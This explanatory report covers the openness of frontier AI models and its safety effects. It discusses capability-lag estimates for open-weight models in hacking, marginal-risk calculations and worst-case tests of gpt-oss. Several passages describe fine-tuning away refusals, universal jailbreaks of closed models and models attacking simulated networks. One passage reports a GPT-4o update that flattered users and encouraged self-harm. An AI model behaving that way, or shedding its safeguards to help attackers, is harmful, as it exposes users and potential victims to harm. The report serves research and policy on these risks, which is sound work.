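# How openness and interoperability of frontier AI platforms affect safety

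## What can be opened on an AI platform

An AI platform is open to the extent that people outside the company that built it can inspect, run, alter or connect to its parts. Openness matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and for the chatbots, phone assistants and office tools that companies build on them. Openness can both help and harm safety. A hospital, a security researcher and a criminal can all use a model that anyone can download. A model that one company keeps on its own servers is easier to police, but everyone else depends on that company to police it well.

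Most of the public argument concerns weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes its training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through services run by the developer or its partners, such as a chat application or an API. An API lets other software send requests to a model on its provider's servers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control all your dealings with it.

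Which safeguards work depends on where the model runs. A safeguard is any measure against harmful use, such as refusal training, request filters, monitoring or account bans. The developer of a closed model can use all four. Only refusal training remains in a downloaded model, and a user can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further.

### The parts and how far each can open

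The words "open" and "closed" came into the AI debate from software. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that they fit AI badly. In open-source software, nearly all the value is in the source code, so whether a program is open depends mostly on whether its code is public and how it is licensed. The paper counts eight components in an AI system. Different companies control them, and each can be open to a different degree.

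| Part | What it consists of | A more open case | A more closed case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Chips, data centres, electricity | RISC-V, a freely licensed basis for chip designs | Nvidia's own chip designs |
| Training data | The text, images and other material a model learns from | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | The data behind Mistral 7B, which its developer kept secret |
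| Source code | Programs that train the model and run it | The code for running DeepSeek R1 | The code of OpenAI's GPT models |
| Weights | The learned numbers | DeepSeek R1 | Anthropic's Claude |
| System prompts | Standing instructions that the provider adds to a user's request | Claude, xAI's Grok | Google's Gemini |
| Operational controls and records | Filters, test reports, usage logs | Published summaries of a model's tests and limits | Logs of how people use a model |
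| Application layer | User interface, API, tools, stored user history | Open WebUI, a chat interface that anyone can modify and host | A product whose maker controls the interface, the tools and the logs |
| People | Researchers, engineers, the contractors who rate outputs | Projects that accept work from anyone | Contracts that bar staff from joining a rival |

Claude is partly open, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts but withholds its weights. Several things buyers care about, such as the API, the tools a model can call and the stored history of a user's conversations, belong to the application layer. The list omits device functions, such as the button or spoken phrase that wakes a phone's assistant. The European Union's decision on Android concerns these functions.

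A buyer can learn little about a model from the word "open". In early 2026, Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten well-known models and found that six had downloadable weights. Of those six, only Nvidia's Nemotron-4 came with its training code and part of its training data, while Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 had licences that restrict use. The researchers could not find public usage logs or running performance records for any of the ten. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the counts may not hold for current ones.

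There are degrees within a single row as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, set out seven levels of access to a model:

- no outside access
- use through one application
- use through an API
- an API that also allows fine-tuning
- downloadable weights
- weights, data and code under a licence that restricts use
- weights, data and code without restrictions

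People often call the first four "closed", but a customer who can fine-tune a hosted model can do many things that a chatbot user cannot.

Investigators can also use each part to answer a different safety question. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. With the training data, investigators could check whether the system was trained on enough night scenes or wheelchairs. With the weights, they could study how it reaches its decisions. With the logs, they could find out something downloadable weights would not show, which is whether the car failed to detect her, mistook her for a shadow or braked too late.

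The dangers differ by part too. Nobody can recall weights after release. Training data may contain medical records. An attacker can use error logs to find a system's blind spots, and makers of deepfakes can train against a published detector until it no longer detects their fakes. The parts also limit one another, since open weights are of little use to someone who cannot get the chips to run them. Nobel and colleagues therefore ask "What is open, how open is it, and to what end?" instead of whether a system is open.

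### Openness, interoperability, portability and access

Four ideas run together in this debate. Openness in the strict sense means that anyone may look at a part, use it or change it, as with a recipe that a restaurant prints in a cookbook. Interoperability is the ability of products from different companies to work together and use each other's functions. The web is the familiar case. Any browser can open almost any site because developers chose shared standards over closed services such as AOL, as Krikorian (2026) recalls in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*

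Data portability is a user's ability to take their own records to another provider, the way people keep a phone number when they change carriers. In AI, the records are mostly conversation history and whatever an assistant has stored about its user. Third-party access lets particular outsiders use or examine something that is closed to the public, as when an independent mechanic has access to a tractor's software. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, points out that tractor makers long denied that access to the farmers who had bought the machines.

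A platform can be open in one of these ways and closed in others. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data, but does not release Claude's weights. An open-weight model can run inside an application that doesn't let users export their history. Krikorian thinks most of the control now lies in the software around the model. For example, one developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice line from the same open model. He is right that the surrounding software makes these products different, but it still matters whether the weights are open, because a model's developer can't cut off scammers who have downloaded it, as a company hosting it for them could.

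### Five safety outcomes

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their systemic category is broad and covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy. For judging openness, it is more useful to replace that category with three narrower outcomes, which makes five in all.

- Deliberate misuse: someone uses a model to defraud people, break into computers or work on a weapon.
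- Accidents: a system does harm that nobody intended. Examples are a wrong medical answer, or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools, accounts or other software) that deletes the wrong files.
- Shared failures: one flaw or outage hits many users at once because they all rely on the same model or provider.
- Loss of outside scrutiny: only the developer is in a position to find out what is wrong.
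- Power held by too few: a handful of companies or governments control something that everyone else needs.

Publishing weights tends to help with the last two and make the first worse. It can reduce or worsen shared failures. When a closed provider goes down, all its customers lose service at once. But businesses that build on the same open model inherit the same flaws, and Bengio and colleagues note that the model's developer cannot make them install a fix.

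### Who decides

The developer decides first what to open, and it cannot reverse a decision to publish weights. Its motives are often commercial. Nobel and colleagues interpret Meta's release of Llama as a way to draw outside programmers to Meta's technology and to undercut rivals who charge for access.

Regulators can require tests, grant exemptions or force a company to let rivals connect. In August 2026 the White House told AI companies that its voluntary pre-release testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

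Buyers have more influence over openness than they tend to use. Nobel and colleagues observe that governments can use contracts to require open documentation and standard interfaces even when the model itself stays proprietary. Krikorian advises developers who rely on a closed API to keep a second, open model ready for use. This helps protect them against lock-in, where customers stay with a provider even though they would prefer another because switching is too expensive or difficult.

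### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and some officials in Washington considered restrictions. The release set off an industry campaign to defend open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July the campaigners published an open letter, whose 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the full text, listed more than 270 signatories.

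The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable in capability to the advanced AI that attackers use. They say outsiders can examine an open model and help repair it, while a closed one can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. In their view, if most use depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. They add that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and protect customers from lock-in. They also concede "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control weights after release and altered copies are hard to trace. They want evaluation and protections against demonstrated harms, but oppose prohibition. They do not specify a capability level above which developers should withhold weights.

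Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In the reply, which Anthropic published, he says his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes the weights. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights potentially carry a higher risk here, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the model. He argues that banning American businesses from using such models would not help, since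 the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei asks instead for three measures:

- tighter controls on chip sales to China
- action against industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed

He accepts most of the letter's economic argument, but rejects the ideas that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years.

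The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories write that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety, so the two sides' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggested. The harder disagreement is over what happens to an open model that fails a test, and Amodei does not say. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a commentary by a self-described neutral, finds his position ambiguous because of this omission and because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

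The effect of a test depends largely on what it requires. Nobel and colleagues give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety measures after release that no open-weight developer could carry out. Such a rule would in practice ban open-weight release of the models it covers, but a rule that only required measuring capabilities before release would not necessarily do so.

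Both camps have money at stake. Closed-model companies benefit when regulators scrutinize open models, and critics such as David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, warn of regulatory capture, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The same article cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI, a signatory, was privately lobbying alongside Anthropic to restrict Chinese open models. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they aren't evidence of which claims are true.

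### The order of questions

When judging a platform, it is best to look first at whether its weights have been released, because nobody can reverse a release, and then at what a contract or a law can still change.

1. Which part would the developer open, to whom, and for what purpose?
2. If it is the weights, what is the marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible? The answer depends partly on the capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.
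3. Which safeguards would still work after a determined user had fine-tuned the model?
4. What would defenders gain? Staff at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in.
5. Would a narrower release bring most of the benefit? The developer could start with a few users and widen the circle as tests and fixes are completed (staged release), or reserve some functions for vetted users (trusted access).
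6. Can outside researchers test whatever stays closed, and on whose terms?
7. Which other products and agents can connect to the platform, and what could an attacker send through the connection?
8. Does any law oblige the company to let rivals connect, and what may it refuse on safety grounds?
9. What happens to customers if the provider fails, changes its terms or withdraws the model?
10. Does competition push the developer to spend more on safety, or less?
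11. When something goes wrong after release, who can trace the copies, repair the flaw and answer for the harm?

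## Measuring what open weights add to misuse

Someone who wants to break into a company's network can already use older models, free hacking software and published guides, so any estimate of marginal risk has to start from what those allow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) credits the idea of marginal risk to Kapoor and colleagues (2024) and describes it as central to many current risk analyses.

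Developers now apply it to their own models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Beam's developer, found the model's knowledge of chemistry comparable to that of other open-weight models. The report also considered the practical barriers that a would-be poisoner faces outside the model, and concluded that Beam would not increase the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity.

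### Estimating marginal risk in five steps

1. Name the threat. "Cybercrime" is too broad to measure. "A gang locks a small company's files and demands a ransom" is narrow enough to count.
2. Name the actor. A model that turns a beginner into a passable hacker may add almost nothing for an intelligence agency with its own experts.
3. List the tools this actor already has. The list should include earlier open-weight models, and any closed model that the actor can trick into helping.
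4. Estimate what the new model adds. The comparison is between the same actor with and without it: how many more attacks succeed, or how much cheaper each one becomes. For an open-weight model, the test has to assume that the actor will fine-tune away its refusals.
5. Estimate how long it will be before an equivalent model appears anyway. The harm continues after that date, but withholding this model would no longer have prevented it.

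The fourth step often produces a range instead of a number. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Hacking is easier to measure because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. Most of the public evidence on the fourth and fifth steps concerns hacking.

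### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. A technical person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight required ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.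 V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. AISI gives this test less weight because it has few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill or has lost track of a long task.

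From the two tests together, AISI put the capability lag at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone running the weights on other hardware would pay a different amount. The savings matter most for crimes that depend on volume. A gang that expects a large ransom from one hospital will hardly notice a $15 bill, but the cost adds up for a gang that targets thousands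 of small firms.

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose release led to the July 2026 dispute over open weights, trailed the best American models by much more in hacking than in general ability. UK AISI and its American government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together before Moonshot published the weights (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

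On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The evaluators also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

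However, an average can hide the fact that an attacker may need only one success. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten runs. If its true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who could run it 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the attacker by the second attempt. Still, the evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it initial access.

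### Other estimates of the lag

CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2 alone and found it similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at hacking, but to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability and calculates how far the best open model trails on it. Its *Open-weight models* separately lists an October 2026 estimate for hacking, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and also lists a test in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

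| Evaluator | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
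| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Open models in general | About 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | Open models in general | 5.7 months |

All of these estimates fall between four and seven months, which is closer agreement than one would expect from such different methods. But the evaluators disagree about where open models are closest to the frontier. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer in hacking than overall, while Epoch's figures suggest the opposite.

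AISI measures a model's hacking ability by the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as a frontier model can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, so a month's lag may now represent a larger difference in ability.

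### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from what each test contains. Open-model developers, like closed ones, can train for particular skills. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding security flaws, then held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A model trained like this can be near the frontier on one benchmark and well behind on others. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, likens GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months before Z.ai's August release. The two were almost level on ExploitBench, with 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Epoch AI's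 longer estimate of the lag comes from an index it built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks.

Even scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare across evaluators. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test, while the best closed models in the government test of Kimi K3 reached the final stage on almost half the tasks. Presumably the two teams gave the models different budgets or counted success differently.

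Epoch's estimate of the lag also depends on its rule for "catching up". For each day in its period, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it resampled its benchmark scores at random many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors open models. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, but the margins of error overlap widely. If an open model must have the higher score to count as level, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. Applying that stricter rule throughout raises Epoch's average lag from four months to six.

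AISI and Epoch also use different dates to measure the lag. AISI counts from one model's release to another's, while Epoch averages over every day, including the weeks when the leading open model is aging and has not been replaced. If an open model is four months behind when it comes out, and the next one arrives three months later, the lag grows to seven months and averages five and a half, but an evaluator who looked only at release day would report four.

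*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the related problem of how to date the lag between closed and open models. OpenAI's o1-preview passed a certain score in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open R1 passed it 4.3 months later, in January. It isn't obvious whether that lag describes September or January. Marginal risk depends on the lag still to come, which nobody can observe at the time of the decision. The analysis also points out that the lag can look too long because benchmark operators tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

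An attacker's budget may matter more than any of this. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured, where task length doubles every 5.7 months. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up for their whole lag behind closed models by spending more, and open models are cheap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in November 2026 the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt, while an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use met 81% at $17 to $46.

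### Unreleased models make the lag look shorter

Epoch thinks its general estimate of how far open models trail the frontier is probably too low, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Epoch also can only rank models with enough public scores, and the leading closed companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for commercial or safety reasons. If a company has been using a stronger model internally for three months, the real gap is larger than the published figure.

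How much this matters depends on the decision. It matters a good deal to a closed developer deciding whether to publish the weights of its best model, because publishing them would give attackers abilities they might otherwise wait much longer for. It also matters to defenders with early access, who have more time to prepare than the published lag suggests. But an unreleased model does not belong on a list of the tools criminals already have, because they cannot use it.

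### What a model will agree to do

Lag estimates compare what models can do, and evaluators try to keep refusals from affecting the comparison. In the Kimi K3 test, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the filters around the American models, though ordinary customers get those models with the filters on.

The nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

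Government testers found much the same with hacking. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but a few more attempts overcame the refusal. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, though it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. That resistance protects people only when Z.ai or another careful company hosts the model.

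The third step of the estimate should therefore use the most capable model that will actually help the attacker as its baseline. If a closed model reliably refuses, an open release at the same level could add a lot. But many closed models do not reliably refuse. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Until the companies fix these, an open model of similar ability adds less than the comparison with Opus 4.7 implies.

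### A worked example

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

added harm = extra misuse per month × months gained

"Months gained" is how much sooner attackers get the ability because of the release. The capability lag is a reasonable estimate for a frontier developer who would be the first to publish weights at a given capability level. For a developer further back, a better estimate is the time until someone else publishes an equally capable open model, which can be much shorter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot had scheduled the weights of Kimi K3, which did better on both hacking tests, for release on 27 July. This suggests that GLM-5.2 gave attackers its level of hacking ability about six weeks sooner.

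The figures in this example are invented, except for the shortest and longest periods, which come from the measurements above. Suppose gangs with no skilled hackers use their present tools to carry out 200 successful ransom attacks on small firms each month. Tests suggest that a new open-weight model would raise this by 5%, or 10 attacks a month, and the developer expects a rival to publish an equivalent model in five months. The release then adds 10 × 5 = 50 successful attacks. If each costs the victim $80,000, the added harm is $4 million.

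| Case (invented) | Extra attacks per month | Months gained | Added attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Central | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| High | 30 | 7 | 210 |

The high estimate is 35 times the low one, although none of the inputs looks extreme. A developer who publishes only the central estimate leaves out most of what a regulator needs to know.

The formula also ignores the time gangs take to adopt a tool. If the extra attacks grew steadily from zero to 10 a month over the five months, the total would be 25 instead of 50. The formula understates the effect of the release if rivals learn from the released model and produce their equivalent sooner, because the wait is then short partly due to the release itself. The result is also a gross figure, since it doesn't subtract any attacks that defenders prevent by using the same weights.

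### How small steps compound

The most serious weakness of marginal risk as a measure is that its baseline moves. Suppose five developers release open-weight models one after another, and each adds 4% to successful attacks compared with the tools available just before. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, and no single release looks reckless, but together the five increases compound to about 22%. In the invented example, the gangs would go from 200 successful attacks a month to 243.

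The summer of 2026 partly fit this pattern. In about ten weeks, the leading open-weight model for hacking went from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 and then to GLM-5.3. The first two were 8 percentage points apart on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on a victim's machine in the government test, while GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete attacks in Anthropic's test. The two tests were not identical, so the size of the change from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3 is uncertain, but a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would have missed part of the total change.

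Beam's assessment is open to the same objection. Each new model could be comparable to other open-weight models even while the field steadily improves. Releases that each add nothing would also add nothing together, but current tests can't distinguish a model that adds nothing from one that adds a little. With 41 tasks, one extra success raises the score by 2.4 percentage points, and evaluators will usually call two models that close together "similar".

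Someone defending the method could reply that the 22% depends on the steps multiplying freely, when in practice gangs may run out of people to negotiate ransoms, or firms may improve their defences between releases. The fifth developer could prevent only the last 4% by holding back, so marginal risk is the right measure of what that developer can change. But a regulator has to consider whether the total has become unacceptable, and marginal risk is a poor measure of that.

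A practical remedy is to calculate the risk twice, once against the newest tools and once against the tools that existed on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. The fifth developer would then report both 4% and 22%. Reporting both figures does not settle who should stop. If a regulator limited the fixed-date figure to 20%, the first four developers could publish and the fifth could not, although all five had added the same percentage. Developers who saw the limit approaching would also have a reason to release before finishing their tests.

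## Testing which safeguards survive release

A developer that publishes weights gives up every safeguard that works outside the model, including request filters, monitoring, account bans and the ability to withdraw the model. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the filters and needs no account.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people now download more than three million times a month. Honest users of the open model also lose the safeguards around OpenAI's hosted products.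 According to the *gpt-oss model card*, some businesses will need to add their own to match them.

The model's training to refuse and its ignorance of whatever it never learned are safeguards in the weights themselves, so they stay with every copy. Refusals are the weaker safeguard. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, the most cautious of which refused almost every dangerous biology question, and no open-weight model came close. Users can also remove refusals. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release. A developer that measures only how often its published version refuses therefore learns little about what a criminal could do with it.

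### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

In a worst-case test, a developer tries to bring out the most dangerous abilities it can from its own model before release, then compares the result with what attackers could already get elsewhere. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b.

1. They defined the attacker: a technically skilled group that can gather specialist data and spend at least $1 million on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.
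2. They trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
3. They trained it further in two dangerous fields. For biology they used specialist questions and a web browser. For hacking they used 264 practice challenges.
4. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with human experts and three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The o3 in the biology tests was a version that doesn't refuse, to stand in for what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model.

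The threshold was the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. OpenAI also found that, on most biology tests, at least one rival open model already scored as well as the unaltered gpt-oss or nearly as well. It concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do with open models in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier.

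The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would risk detection on a live network.

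### What the test could miss

Some errors in this comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. OpenAI gave only its own model the malicious training, so the open rivals' worst-case abilities were likely higher than their scores. Other errors probably made gpt-oss look less dangerous. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and OpenAI did not try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

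METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. One recommendation led to a correction because an early version of the laboratory-procedure test had overestimated performance. METR also asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore read the scores but cannot tell which score would have stopped the release.

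METR's task was narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask whether it should release the model. It also left better-funded actors out of the threat model. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights. Leaving out such actors seems a serious omission, since the start-up would need no bad intentions and criminals would get the new weights for free.

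Any such test depends on the attacker the developer assumes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that, before testing, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An open developer has to get this right before release because, unlike a closed developer, it can't tighten its filters later, which is a reason to leave a wider safety margin. Concordia AI and Z.ai (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that open models should trigger concern at lower levels of measured capability than closed ones.

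### How later models changed the conclusion

Nothing published since contradicts OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss, but later models have made the same kind of result less reassuring. o3, the model used for comparison, already scored 43.8% on a test of practical virology, where experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. An open-weight model could now be slightly worse than the best closed model and still be better than the experts.

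The change in hacking is larger. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested failed on the simulated networks. Eleven months later, UK AISI / CAISI tested the hosted version of Kimi K3, and it completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten runs. The networks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Kimi K3 succeeded without the fine-tuning for hacking that a worst-case test would have added.

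Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued, and that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Few other developers presented comparable tests at first. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting such tests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

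If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning anything dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data. They flagged training documents that contained listed keywords, then used a small AI classifier to decide which of those to drop. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

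The researchers then tried to teach the models what had been filtered out, using biology texts as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps (each a small adjustment to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

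The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They think good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, since the stand-in texts and their test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

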